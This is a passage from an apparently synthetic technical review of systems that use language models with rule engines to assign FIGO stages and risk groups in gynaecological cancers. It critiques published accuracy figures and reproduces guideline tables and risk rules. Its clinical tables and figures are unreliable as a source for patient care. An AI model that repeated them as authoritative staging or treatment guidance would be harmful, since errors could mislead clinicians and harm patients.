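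In extraction with a rule engine, the LLM only fills in a form with values such as depth of invasion (60%, source: pathology report), LVSI (focal) and sentinel nodes (0/4). The engine then checks the FIGO criteria in order until one is met, in this case invasion of at least half the myometrium, and returns stage IB with the molecular class added. The LLM can still copy a value wrongly, and the programmer can encode a rule wrongly. But a reviewer can check the form against the record and the code against the FIGO table, and the code needs checking only once per FIGO edition.

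*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the rule engine in MedDEx, a system that assigns patients with lung cancer to one of nine treatment scenarios. The comparison gave every method the same patient findings and the correct stage, so the methods differed only in how they applied the rules.

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact agreement with the reference |
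|---|---|
| LLM with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
| LLM with the guideline's entry rules as well | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% |

The LLMs in the study were small. The reference scenarios came from a keyword search of clinicians' treatment plans, so the 79.9% figure does not measure correct care. With step-by-step reasoning, the LLM chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the rule engine did (94.2%), but it was less accurate than the rule engine at choosing the exact scenario within the group. Such an error is like getting stage I right but the substage wrong.

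### EndoGov's agents and rules

*EndoGov* uses extraction with a rule engine, but its output is one of four risk groups and not a FIGO stage. (ENDORISK, an older tool, gives probabilities instead.) Its developers write the design as a formula:

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

The components P turn the patient's data x into findings, and the component G applies the set of rules R to those findings to reach the decision D. A conventional model computes D(x) = f(x) in one step, so no one can inspect a finding or enforce a rule before it produces an answer. A developer can run rules on the finished answer, which may correct it but does not show which finding was wrong.

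P consists of three "specialist agents". The pathology agent compares digitised slides with stored examples of each tumour type and grade. Its first choice was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came from confusing grade 2 with grade 3 endometrioid tumours. The molecular agent reads the POLE, mismatch repair and p53 results if the record has them, and otherwise estimates the molecular class from RNA data, which reflect gene activity. The clinical agent reads age, stage and other entries from structured tables.

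A governance agent then compares the findings with 12 rules. If several rules match, the one with the lowest priority number wins.

| Priority | Condition | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | p53 abnormal, any stage | High |
| 2 | Exception: p53 abnormal, stage IA, no muscle invasion | High–intermediate |
| 3 | MMRd, stage II or above | High–intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or above | High |
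| 4 | Serous, clear cell or undifferentiated type | High |
| 4 | Stage IVB | High |
| 10 | NSMP, stage IA, grade 1–2 endometrioid | Low |
| 10 | NSMP, stage IB or grade 3 | Intermediate |
| 10 | MMRd, stage IA or IB | Intermediate |
| 10 | MMRd with LVSI or deep muscle invasion | High–intermediate |
| 10 | No other rule matches | Governance agent decides |

Rules with priorities 1–4 assign the risk group, and the LLM can't override them. They determined the group in 279 of the 541 cases in the main test. The other 262 went to the priority-10 rules, and the LLM reasoned over guideline passages when the system's confidence was low.

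The POLE rule shows why the order matters. One patient's tumour looked like a high-grade serous carcinoma on the slides but had a POLE mutation. A conventional model that blends slide and genetic data rated her high risk, whereas EndoGov applied the POLE rule and returned low risk. The developers also added false high-risk features to all 48 POLE-mutated cases, and none changed risk group.

However, clinicians should read such a table before trusting it. Under FIGO 2023, a POLE mutation can lower the stage only in stages I and II, but EndoGov's printed POLE rule has no stage limit. Taken literally, the rule would place a woman with a POLE-mutated cancer and liver metastases in the low-risk group. The printed MMRd rule also takes priority over the rule for stage III, but the developers' tally of applied rules includes no case decided by the MMRd rule, so the software may differ from the table.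 One researcher compiled the rules and another checked them against the guidelines. A review by three gynaecological oncologists was still being planned.

### What EndoGov's results measure

EndoGov's risk group matched the reference for 94.3% of 541 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public research collection. The best conventional model matched it for 90.4%. The developers also gave several simpler systems the same specialist reports to find out which parts of EndoGov mattered.

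| System | Accuracy | Violations of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules alone | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules plus a simple statistical model | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.93% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 46% is a poor guide to current models. The rest of the table is more useful to a buyer. Rules alone were correct for four in five patients, and the effect of adding an LLM depended on the model. With Qwen, the full system did slightly worse than the rules alone. A hospital that can't run a strong LLM might do as well with rules and a simple statistical model, which is also easier to maintain.

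The reported 0.93% violation rate covers only the 224 patients for whom the system had found something that triggered a mandatory rule. The final risk group broke that rule for two of them, which is 0.89%. Both had p53 abnormal tumours, and the software wrongly applied the exception for stage IA without muscle invasion. The error was in the encoded rules, so it recurred with every LLM the developers tried.

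If the system misses a finding, no rule fires and the violation rate does not count the error. A separate audit checked for some of these misses in 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. EndoGov detected the finding in 201 patients and missed it in 11. Six of those 11 were still assigned to the right group, which left five errors (2.4%). The developers report no violations in this audit when the system detected the finding, but they had excluded 12 borderline cases, including the two known violations.

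Detection was more accurate when the molecular agent had laboratory results to read (98.6% in 365 patients) than when it had to estimate the patient's class from RNA (85.2% in 176 patients). Even the higher figure may not hold in a hospital, because EndoGov took the laboratory results from structured database fields. The study did not test the harder task of finding "POLE: no pathogenic variant" in a scanned letter with an LLM.

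The developers then ran EndoGov on 95 patients from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), and accuracy fell to 84.2%. All 15 errors occurred among the 20 patients whose molecular class the system had got wrong. In 14 of the errors, it put a high-risk patient in a lower-risk group, which is the more dangerous type of error because she might miss treatment she needs.

The CPTAC result shows that EndoGov followed the guideline, but it can't establish that the risk groups are clinically correct, because the reference labels came from the same guideline tables that EndoGov encodes. If the guideline puts a patient in the wrong risk group, the label and the output will both be wrong but still count as a match. The TCGA labels seem to have a similar origin, since the developers describe the POLE and p53 groups as having nearly uniform labels "after guideline mapping". Survival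 is a more independent check. In TCGA, patients whom EndoGov classified as high risk had about seven times the hazard of death of those it classified as low risk (hazard ratio 7.33, 95% confidence interval 2.94–18.28). But one would expect roughly this result if the guideline's groups predict survival and the software follows them.

### When the inputs are wrong

Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx, which uses a rule engine, with a single LLM working through each clinical guideline itself. On a benchmark of 7,458 cases covering 440 guidelines, the rule engine raised agreement with the guideline's conclusion from 83.2% to 96.3% with one LLM and from 74.3% to 92.2% with another.

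MedDEx was also tested on the records of 1,000 patients with lung cancer, in Chinese and in English. The LLM extracted the findings, and a calculator worked out the TNM stage under the AJCC rules. Depending on the model and the language, this gave the exact stage in 18.2–31.9% of cases, compared with 0.1–3.4% when the LLM assigned the stage directly. The calculator greatly improved accuracy, but most patients were still given the wrong stage.

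The full TNM classification is right less often than any single category because all three categories must be right. With one LLM on the English records, T was right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. If errors in the three categories were independent, all three would be right in about 25% of cases, close to the observed 26.9%. Errors also compound in FIGO staging. If an LLM extracts each of nine staging inputs correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all nine will be right in only 63% of patients. Some of those errors would not change the stage, but reporting accuracy per finding still makes the system look better than reporting accuracy per patient.

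Lu and colleagues also tested the same treatment rules with worse inputs. Agreement with the reference scenario fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when the rules received a free-text patient profile and the stage predicted by the LLM instead of structured findings.

MedDEx used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and a larger model would probably read the records better. Bhayana, Jajodia and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-4, on written MRI reports of masses in or near the ovary in *Accuracy of Large Language Model-based Automatic Calculation* (*Radiology*, 2025). The Ovarian-Adnexal Reporting and Data System (O-RADS) scores these masses from 1 to 5, with higher scores for a greater risk of cancer. The study compared two ways of working out the score. In one, GPT-4 received the O-RADS rules and some examples and chose the score itself. In the hybrid, GPT-4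 classified the features of the mass and a fixed formula calculated the score.

The hybrid was right for 97% of 173 masses and GPT-4 alone for 90%. Reports written before the hospital adopted O-RADS used less standard wording, and on these the figures were 95% and 87%. The original radiologists' scores, where recorded, were right 88% of the time. This is good evidence for dividing the work, because both arms used the same model and reports. However, it comes from one centre, and the reference was an expert's score, not whether the mass proved to be cancer.

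Most of the hybrid's remaining errors came from misclassified features, such as solid tissue that takes up contrast. Radiologists also find this feature difficult. The review *O-RADS MRI risk stratification system* cites a study in which radiologists misclassified 139 of 1,502 masses, 104 of them because they misinterpreted solid tissue. The formula will give the wrong score if the radiologist misreads the scan, even if the LLM extracts the report perfectly.

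The features an LLM extracts can also go to a trained classifier instead of a published formula. *Automated O-RADS Risk Stratification Using a Large Language Model Analysis* describes a system that does this for ultrasound reports, and its classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on 513 cases. The two O-RADS studies used different scans and reports, so their accuracies are not comparable. With a trained classifier, clinicians lose the main benefit of extraction, which is being able to check the score against a published table.

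### The case against rule engines

Fixed rules have to be updated when guidelines change. EndoGov encodes European guidelines from 2021 and 2022, but the European societies issued a new edition in 2025. Its developers estimate that each update takes 3–5 person-days, including testing and clinical sign-off. That seems manageable for one cancer, but the work grows for a hospital that stages several, because it must track each set of FIGO rules and each treatment guideline separately. Lu and colleagues had two AI coding assistants draft their rule code, then checked it against the source guidelines themselves. Drafting may therefore become easy, but clinicians will still have to review the result, and a mistake they miss will affect every patient to whom the rule applies.

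With guideline prompting, the hospital still has to supply the current guideline text and test whether the model follows it. A model trained on years of FIGO 2009 reports may revert to the old rules. With a rule engine, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases after each change and see exactly which stages differ.

Rule engines also cannot process vague language, because they accept only predefined values. Reports contain phrases such as "suspicious node" or "invasion of approximately half the myometrium", which the LLM has to convert into values, and it is weakest at this task. In *Phenotyping prostate cancer in a national health system using large language models*, 98–100% of the node and bone metastases that the LLM extracted from reports of specialised PET-CT scans were correct. The figure was lower for pelvic MRI reports (84–86%), largely because of ambiguous wording.

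The LLM can weigh a hedged phrase in context, which is some reason to let it keep assigning risk groups, especially since EndoGov's rules alone did worst in NSMP tumours, whose risk depends on several findings together. The case for letting it assign the stage is weaker, because it can't work out the extent of LVSI if the pathologist left it out. The form needs an entry for "present, extent not stated".

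Developers also need to decide what happens when rules conflict. EndoGov chooses the higher risk group when two rules of equal priority disagree, but for cervical cancer, FIGO 2018 requires the lower stage when in doubt. Code reused from one cancer for another could therefore break a published rule without producing an error message.

The most serious objection is that a computed stage looks certain even when the inputs are incomplete. *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer* (Jo, Noh and Joo, 2025) provides an example. An LLM running on the hospital's own computers extracts 16 findings from a pathology report. A knowledge graph, which is a database of findings and the links between them, then applies the AJCC rules in a fixed order. Extraction was 97.3% accurate on 150 reports from the main dataset and 93.8% accurate on 88 reports from other institutions.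 The average F1 score for the stage, which penalises both missed and false assignments (1 is perfect), was 0.930 on the main dataset and 0.833 on the reports from other institutions.

Pathology reports seldom mention distant metastases, so the system assumes that there are none unless the report states otherwise. Jo and colleagues argue that this is justified because surgeons remove the prostate only when the cancer appears localised. Among the 88 outside reports, 16 lacked enough information for a stage, so the correct answer was "Unknown", but the system gave 11 of them a definite stage. The main cause was the entry "pMx", which means that the pathologist could not assess metastasis. The LLM recorded it as "not mentioned", which the rules then converted to "no metastasis".

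The system also had consistency checks, such as a flag for reports with positive nodes but a node-negative stage. These checks flagged five of the 150 main reports but none of the outside reports, which contained the 11 false stages. Checks that compare findings with each other can catch contradictions, but not errors caused by a missing finding. A similar default for unexamined nodes in endometrial cancer would also pass every check.

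EndoGov has a related weakness. It sets its confidence to the maximum whenever a rule of priority 1–4 applies, even if the molecular class the rule relies on was only estimated from RNA. Its developers simulated a remedy in which the system releases a result only when it has direct laboratory findings and refers all other patients to a clinician. In the simulation, it handled about two-thirds of the TCGA patients and made five errors.

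## Measuring how often the stage is right

A rule engine can apply every FIGO rule correctly and still give a woman the wrong stage if the LLM misread her pathology report or never received it. To find out how often this happens, a hospital runs the whole system on past patients and compares each stage with a reference standard. The result depends on which patients the hospital chose, who decided the correct stage and how it counted errors. Published studies differ so much on these points that their headline figures are rarely comparable.

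### Choosing the patients and the records

Consecutive patients from the hospital's own clinics give the most realistic estimate, because they include the women with incomplete reports and failed tests, whom researchers often leave out. *Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging* started with 202 MRI reports and excluded 98, mostly because the radiologist had not given a depth of invasion. The test therefore left out reports with the most common gap.

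*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,939 patients from one North Carolina health system, each with one of seven cancers, including ovarian and uterine. It includes only patients diagnosed and first treated there, so that the answers would be somewhere in the record. That is a fair test of whether a model can find information, but it leaves out the many women who arrive at a cancer centre with their biopsy report still in another hospital's files.

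A consecutive series contains few patients with the rarer stages. Only four of the 104 patients in the oral cavity study had stage I cancer. A hospital can add more patients with these stages, but it should report them separately, because changing the mix of patients changes the overall accuracy.

The material the system reads must not state the stage, or the test will measure copying. In *Confirmation of Large Language Models in Head and Neck Cancer Staging*, Kayaalp, Bölek and Yaşar (2025) gave a blinded researcher all the staging data for 202 patients except the stage, and the researcher entered the data into the models. For *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, physicians wrote 108 fictitious reports with findings but no TNM labels. Fictitious reports prevent copying but are probably tidier than real ones. With real records, the tester can delete the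 stage wherever it appears, or give separate results for records that state it.

### Who decides the correct stage

Most tests of staging from scans use experts to set the reference stage. In Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, two senior radiologists set the reference for 552 reports on six cancers, and five junior radiologists staged the same reports for comparison with three versions of ChatGPT. Experts who set a reference should stage each case separately, without seeing the system's answer, before they discuss it. Their rate of disagreement then shows how precisely the test can measure accuracy. If two specialists differ on 10% of cases, a system that scores 93% is not clearly worse than one that scores 96%.

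Studies of treatment advice use guidelines and tumour board decisions as the reference. Rosati, Criscione and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing as consultation service platform or clinical decision support system*, reviewed 12 retrospective studies in gynaecological oncology. Four tested advice on actual patients, all using a guideline as the reference, and three of these also used tumour board decisions. The four studies covered 292 patients, 246 of them from a single study.

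A cancer registry holds thousands of recorded stages to check AI output against, but registry staff make mistakes too. The best evidence on these mistakes in gynaecological cancer comes from a study that had two LLMs extract TNM categories from ordinary hospital reports. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises the study in *Real-world application of large language models for automated TNM staging*, which gives an error rate of 5.5–17.0% for the manual registry entries. This figure and those below are second-hand, so a hospital should check them against the original paper before quoting them.

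| Category and source | Gemini 1.5 (cloud) | Qwen2.5 72B (local) |
|---|---|---|
| T, from pathology reports | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| N, from pathology reports | 99.3% | 92.3% |
| M, from PET-CT reports | 90.9% | 89.5% |

These results are high, but each covers only one category. If errors in the three categories were independent, Gemini would get all three right in about 90% of patients and Qwen in about 80%. The models may also be able to copy some T and N categories, since many pathologists write them in their reports. The M category needs more interpretation. In a second summary, OwnYourAI attributes many of the M errors to the models reading peritoneal spread as distant metastasis. In ovarian cancer, that mistake would change stage III to stage IV.

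If a registry is wrong for 10% of patients, a system that stages every patient correctly will score 90% against it. Differences in recording conventions can lower the score more than registry errors do. *Digital Registrar*, a system that extracts registry data from pathology reports, scored 80.0% for the stage group but 16.4% for distant metastasis (95% confidence interval 13.8–19.4%). Its developers attribute the low figure to a mismatch over how to record metastasis when the report has no evidence of it, so the figure does not show that the system misses five in six metastases.

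Researchers who look into disagreements between a model's output and the reference often find that the reference was wrong. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* attributes many of its discrepancies to the reference labels or to missing documents. In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, correcting errors in the reference answers raised overall accuracy to 88%.

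Such corrections are reasonable but can introduce their own bias. If experts recheck only the cases where the system disagreed with the reference, the system's score can hardly fall, because cases where both are wrong still count as correct. An expert can remedy this by also restaging a random sample of the cases where the system and the reference agreed.

### Agreement with the report and agreement with the final stage

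A system can read the stage correctly from an MRI report and still be wrong against final pathology, so both comparisons are useful. Comparing its answer with the report tests the software, while comparing it with pathology tests the software and the scan together, which is what matters to a surgeon planning an operation. *What New MRI Research Reveals About Endometrial Cancer Staging* (Hall, 2026) reports that substage agreement between MRI and pathology was over 17 percent lower under FIGO 2023 than under FIGO 2009. Because that fall is in the agreement between the scan and pathology, a better LLM can't reverse it.

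How often a system matches the report stage doesn't determine how often it matches the surgical stage. Suppose a system matches the report stage in 90 of 100 women, and the report stage matches the surgical stage in 70. The system could match the surgical stage in as few as 60 women, if its ten reading errors are all among the 70 whose report was right. It could match in as many as 80, if all ten errors are among the other 30 and each gives the surgical stage by chance. The only way to know the actual number is to record both reference stages for every patient.

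For women with advanced cervical cancer who do not have surgery, the nearest equivalent to a surgical stage is the stage the tumour board agreed on after reviewing the examination, the biopsy and all the scans.

### Counting errors in the MRI-report study

Martín-Noguerol and Luna tested an LLM, Cohere's Command-A, on MRI reports. They asked it only for the stage (zero-shot prompting), added instructions (guided prompting), or asked it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Chain-of-thought prompting gave the highest accuracy for both cancers and the fewest severe errors, which they defined as being off by two or more stages.

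The published accuracies imply 51 wrong stages in cervical cancer and 52 in endometrial cancer. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Chain-of-thought prompting | Cervical (FIGO 2018) | Endometrial (FIGO 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| MRI reports | 261 | 555 |
| Exact stage right | 80.5% (75.2–84.8%) | 90.6% (87.9–92.8%) |
| Wrong stages | 51 | 52 |
| Severe errors | 23 | 37 |
| Severe errors as a share of all reports | 8.8% (5.9–12.9%) | 6.7% (4.9–9.1%) |
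| Severe errors as a share of wrong stages | 45% (32–59%) | 71% (58–82%) |

The study gives no good reason to think that a woman with endometrial cancer is less likely to get a badly wrong stage. The model's overall error rate was half as high for endometrial cancer, but the rates of severe error were close and their intervals overlapped. Most of its errors in endometrial cancer were off by two stages or more. A hospital that used the model to stage 200 women with endometrial cancer a year from their MRI reports could expect about 13 severe errors, though anything from 10 to 18 would fit the data.

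The FIGO rules may partly explain this. Missing a metastasis in one pelvic node usually changes the assigned stage from IIIC1 to I, skipping stage II. Confusing IA3 with IIIA1 also skips stage II.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages. For x errors in n patients, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

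When a study finds no severe errors among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a test on 100 patients, that is 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need about 300 patients with no severe errors.

Martín-Noguerol and Luna also measured the FIGO distance, an ordinal score for how far each answer lies from the reference. The usual method is to number the stages in order and average the differences between answer and reference. The result depends heavily on the numbering. IA1 and IB are no distance apart if each main stage is one step, but at least two steps apart if each substage is one, which a two-step threshold would count as a severe error. A study that reports distances or severe errors should therefore state its numbering.

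The number of stages between the assigned and correct answers is also a poor guide to harm. If a system misses an abnormal p53 result and reports IB instead of IIC, the answer is only one stage out, but under the ESGO guideline the error could mean the woman isn't offered radiotherapy and chemotherapy. An average distance would also hide whether errors tend to overstate or understate the risk. Nearly all of EndoGov's external errors understated it. A validation report should therefore list every error with the assigned stage, the correct stage and the treatment each would lead to, which takes about two pages for 50 or 60 errors.

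The MRI-report study scored its three strategies on the same reports it used to pick the best one. This tends to inflate the best strategy's score slightly, so a hospital should confirm the result on new reports. The researchers also checked the reference labels in a small subset of cases in which none of the strategies matched the label, and found only a minority of those labels doubtful. They did not check labels that matched a strategy's answer, so they would have missed cases in which both were wrong.

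The 90.6% also most plausibly measures agreement with a stage that someone could read from the scan. A model given only MRI reports would lack LVSI and molecular class, so it would be unlikely to match the final surgical stage nine times in ten.

### What kappa adds

Suppose 80 of 100 women have stage I cancer, and a useless program prints "stage I" for everyone. Its accuracy is 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

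κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the useless program, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In *Accuracy of large language models in head and neck cancers*, ChatGPT staged 136 of 180 patients correctly (75.6%), with a kappa of 0.706. The two figures are close because the patients were spread over many stages, which kept chance agreement to about 17%.

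Ordinary kappa treats every error alike, whereas weighted kappa gives more weight to errors further from the correct stage, which suits staging better. The value of weighted kappa depends on the weights chosen, so a study should state them. Neither statistic shows which stages the system gets wrong, so the reader also needs a confusion matrix, a table with the correct stages down one side and the assigned stages along the other. In the oral cavity study, for example, ChatGPT 5.4 chose the right T category in 76.0% of reports, but it put seven of the 18 tumours in the most advanced category, T4b, into a lower one.

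Two systems with the same accuracy can also fail on different patients. In the head and neck study, Gemini's accuracy was 75.0%, almost identical to ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT alone was right in 21 cases and Gemini alone in 20. McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two systems on the same patients, uses only those 41 cases, and it found no difference. The 41 cases matter to a hospital because the two systems would have given different answers, which would have prompted someone to check.

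Repeatability needs its own test, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues ran each model three times on every report with identical prompts. A hospital should do the same, and count any change in a patient's stage between runs as a problem, even if the first answer was right.

Evaluators must also decide how to score a blank. The oral cavity team counted missing answers as wrong, and so did Fuchs and colleagues, although the better models often left a value blank because they classified the information as insufficient. This rule penalises a system for leaving a stage blank when it can't be determined. It is better to report both how many patients received a stage and how many of those stages were right. The distinction matters because a clinician can see a blank and fill it in, but a wrong value looks the same as a correct one. Truveta, a health data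 company, says that most errors in its own staging extraction model were missed information and not wrong values.

### The Athens tumour board study

*Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (2026) reports a test that is closer to clinical use than one on single reports. Researchers at Alexandra General Hospital in Athens took 599 consecutive tumour board cases from a two-month period. They entered a standard summary of each case into ChatGPT 5.0, told it to follow the current ESGO guidelines and compared its answers with the board's signed minutes. Each case had its own new session, with one question and one answer.

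ChatGPT and the board agreed on the stage in 462 of the 599 cases, which the paper gives as 77.0%. Disagreement was highest in endometrial cancer (32.6%), followed by cervical cancer (22.0%), and was below 5% in ovarian and vulvar cancer. The researchers attribute the high endometrial rate to the complexity of the revised classification, which is plausible given how often specialists misapply the same rules.

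Agreement on treatment was higher. The two differed on chemotherapy in 8.2% of cases and on targeted therapy in 6.8%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for chemotherapy but 0.56 for targeted therapy, despite slightly better raw agreement on targeted therapy. Few patients are candidates for targeted therapy, so two parties who mostly answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.79 for radiotherapy and 0.64 for surgery. Treatment disagreements were more likely in women with recurrent cancer (odds ratio 2.79, 95% confidence interval 1.52–5.12).

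The treatment figures are also lenient because the researchers counted only major differences, such as surgery instead of chemoradiotherapy, and ignored differences in drug regimen, number of cycles or follow-up.

The staging result has more serious problems. The template for the case summaries included the stage. If this was the stage the board assigned, ChatGPT was given the answer, and the 77% result doesn't measure its ability to stage. If it was an earlier stage from a referral letter, some of the disagreements may come from the letter. The paper also misprints the edition of the staging rules as "FIGO 202", so readers can't rule out that some summaries used FIGO 2009 and others FIGO 2023.

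Recurrent cases make the denominator doubtful. Of the 599 women, 356 were newly diagnosed and 243 had a relapse. FIGO stage describes the cancer at diagnosis and doesn't change when it returns. The researchers report comparing stages for all cases of primary disease, yet they divide by 599. The 462 agreements outnumber the 356 newly diagnosed women, so the count must include relapsed patients. If all 137 disagreements were among the newly diagnosed women, agreement in that group would be 61.5%.

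The numbers by cancer type do not add up either. The paper lists 230 endometrial, 228 ovarian, 100 cervical and 4 vulvar cancers, a total of 562. The "4" is probably a misprint for 41, which would bring the total to 599 and fit the reported 9.8% disagreement on surgery for vulvar cancer (4 of 41). That error is harmless, but there is a larger discrepancy in the staging results. The disagreement rates for the four cancers imply about 110 staging disagreements, whereas the overall figure implies 137. On the lower count, agreement would be about 82%. The abstract also gives the 32.6% as the rate for early-stage endometrial cancer, whereas the results give it for endometrial cancer as a whole.

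The overall disagreement on surgery, printed as 0.5%, can't be right. The rates for endometrial, ovarian and vulvar cancer alone imply at least 5.5%.

The model's identity is also uncertain. The researchers say they used ChatGPT 5.0 in March 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The hospital's ethics approval is dated October 2025, which suggests that the month is wrong rather than the model, but only the researchers can confirm this.

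Staging agreement was much worse in endometrial and cervical cancer than in ovarian cancer, and the gap is too wide for these errors to explain easily. A business case should not cite the 77% as GPT-5's accuracy. A hospital that wants to know how well a current model stages its own patients will have to repeat the test with the stage removed and relapsed patients excluded.

### Newer models and older results

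The most recent staging tests are in other cancers. One, a study of oral cavity cancer published in September 2026, compared five LLMs with two members of a tumour board. Two specialist radiologists set the reference standard by consensus.

| Who or what staged the 104 reports | Overall stage right (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 80.8% (73.1–88.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 78.8% (70.9–86.8%) |
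| ChatGPT 4.1 | 75.0% (66.5–83.5%) |
| ChatGPT 5.0 | 73.1% (64.4–81.7%) |
| Oncologist | 71.2% (62.3–80.0%) |
| Oral surgeon | 68.3% (59.2–77.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.8% (44.1–63.6%) |

The differences between ChatGPT versions, between ChatGPT and Gemini, and between either product and the two clinicians could all be due to chance. With 104 reports, the study was too small to detect a difference of five or six points, so it doesn't show that progress has stopped, only that a newer version doesn't guarantee better staging. The models also applied a 2020 refinement of the staging criteria inconsistently, and DeepSeek assigned one patient to N3c, a category that does not exist. A rule engine would have prevented both kinds of error.

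How a model is set up can affect accuracy more than which model is used. In *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging*, GPT-4o mini staged 61% of cases correctly on its own and 90% when a search program supplied the relevant staging rules. Gemma-3 27B, which can run on a hospital's own computers, went from 59% to 87%. OwnYourAI reports that in the gynaecological registry study, requiring a fixed output format raised accuracy for the T category from 94.4% to 97.1%. A published accuracy figure applies only to the combination of model, prompt, rules and records that was tested, so a hospital that changes any of them needs to test again.

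Longer inputs lower the scores. Fuchs and colleagues gave the models a median of 39 documents per patient. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 score of about 0.8 for summary stage, a registry category much coarser than a FIGO substage. The registry used as the reference may account for part of the shortfall, but the result suggests that accuracy on single reports may not carry over to whole records.

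The gynaecological results most likely to be out of date are those for Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5, along with the studies in Rosati and colleagues' review, whose search ended in February 2025. Martín-Noguerol and Luna tested only Command-A, and a current model might well do better on the same reports, particularly if given the FIGO tables. Even ChatGPT 5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The limits caused by findings missing from the records will remain relevant for longer.

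## Testing risk grades and the treatment advice that follows

A risk grade needs to be tested separately from the stage. An evaluator can check a risk group against the guideline. A predicted risk, such as "18% risk of recurrence", can't be checked from one woman's outcome, because her cancer will either return or not. The evaluator has to follow many women with similar predictions and compare the proportion whose cancer returns with the predicted risk.

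### Risk groups in the 2025 European guideline

Concin and colleagues assign the risk group from the stage, the molecular class and oestrogen receptor (ER) status, which FIGO does not use. ER is a protein that pathologists stain for in the tumour, and the threshold for a positive result is 10% staining. ER status divides the NSMP class in two. In the table below, "NSMP, favourable" means low-grade and ER-positive, and "NSMP, other" means high-grade, ER-negative or both. The first column gives the stage before the molecular step.

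| Stage | POLEmut | MMRd | NSMP, favourable | NSMP, other | p53abn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA1 | Low | Low | Low | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| IA2, IA3 | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
| IB | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate | High | High |
| IC | Low | Low | – | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| IIA | Low | High–intermediate | Intermediate | High | High |
| IIB | Low | High–intermediate | High–intermediate | High | High |
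| IIC | Low | Intermediate or high–intermediate | – | High | High |
| III, IVA | Uncertain | High | High | High | High |

A stage IIC MMRd tumour is high–intermediate risk if it has invaded the cervical stroma or has substantial LVSI, and intermediate risk otherwise. The last row applies only if the surgeon left no tumour behind. These groups exclude women with residual tumour or with stage IVB or IVC disease.

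The ER result can change the treatment without changing the stage. If the woman in the invented summary had an NSMP tumour, her stage would be IBm NSMP whatever the ER result. She would be at intermediate risk if the result was positive, with brachytherapy or no further treatment as her options. If it was negative, she would be at high risk, and the guideline would recommend radiotherapy and chemotherapy. EndoGov's printed rules, which encode earlier editions, have no ER input and would put her at intermediate risk in both cases. A test against those editions would count both answers as correct.

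The label "uncertain risk" also needs care because it covers two groups of tumours with very different treatment advice. Concin and colleagues generally advise against adjuvant therapy for the early-stage tumours in this group. For POLE-mutated tumours in stages III and IVA, they start from high-risk treatment and allow the tumour board to consider reducing it. A summary that prints only "uncertain risk" does not show which advice applies.

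FIGO 2023 and the guideline differ on stage IA3, the low-grade cancer found in both the womb and an ovary. FIGO allows focal LVSI in this stage, but a footnote in the guideline requires no LVSI at all. A woman with focal LVSI and an MMRd tumour is therefore IA3 and low risk under FIGO's wording, but IIIA1 and high risk under the footnote. Her treatment could range from nothing to chemotherapy with radiotherapy, so a hospital should decide which definition to use before it writes the reference answers for a test.

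As with the stage, a missing finding does not always change the risk group. A low-grade IA2 tumour with normal p53 and a positive ER result is low risk whether it is POLE-mutated, MMRd or NSMP. Concin and colleagues therefore allow hospitals to omit POLE testing in low-risk stage I disease where the result would not affect adjuvant treatment. In such a case, an evaluator should penalise a system for inventing a POLE result, but not for giving a risk group without one.

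Stage is a poor substitute for risk group in the middle of the risk range. *Comparative analysis of European guideline-based clinicopathological risk groups* (Loukovaara, Pasanen and colleagues, 2025) compared FIGO 2023 stages with the guideline's 2021 groups in 1,044 patients. Stage IA2 made up 80% of the low-risk group and stage IB 75% of the intermediate group, but the most common stage in the high–intermediate group, IIA, made up only 36%. Stage IIC had the most mixed risk groups, and within it risk group was associated with survival. A validation set of mostly stage IA2 tumours would make almost any system look good at assigning risk groups.

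### Discrimination and calibration

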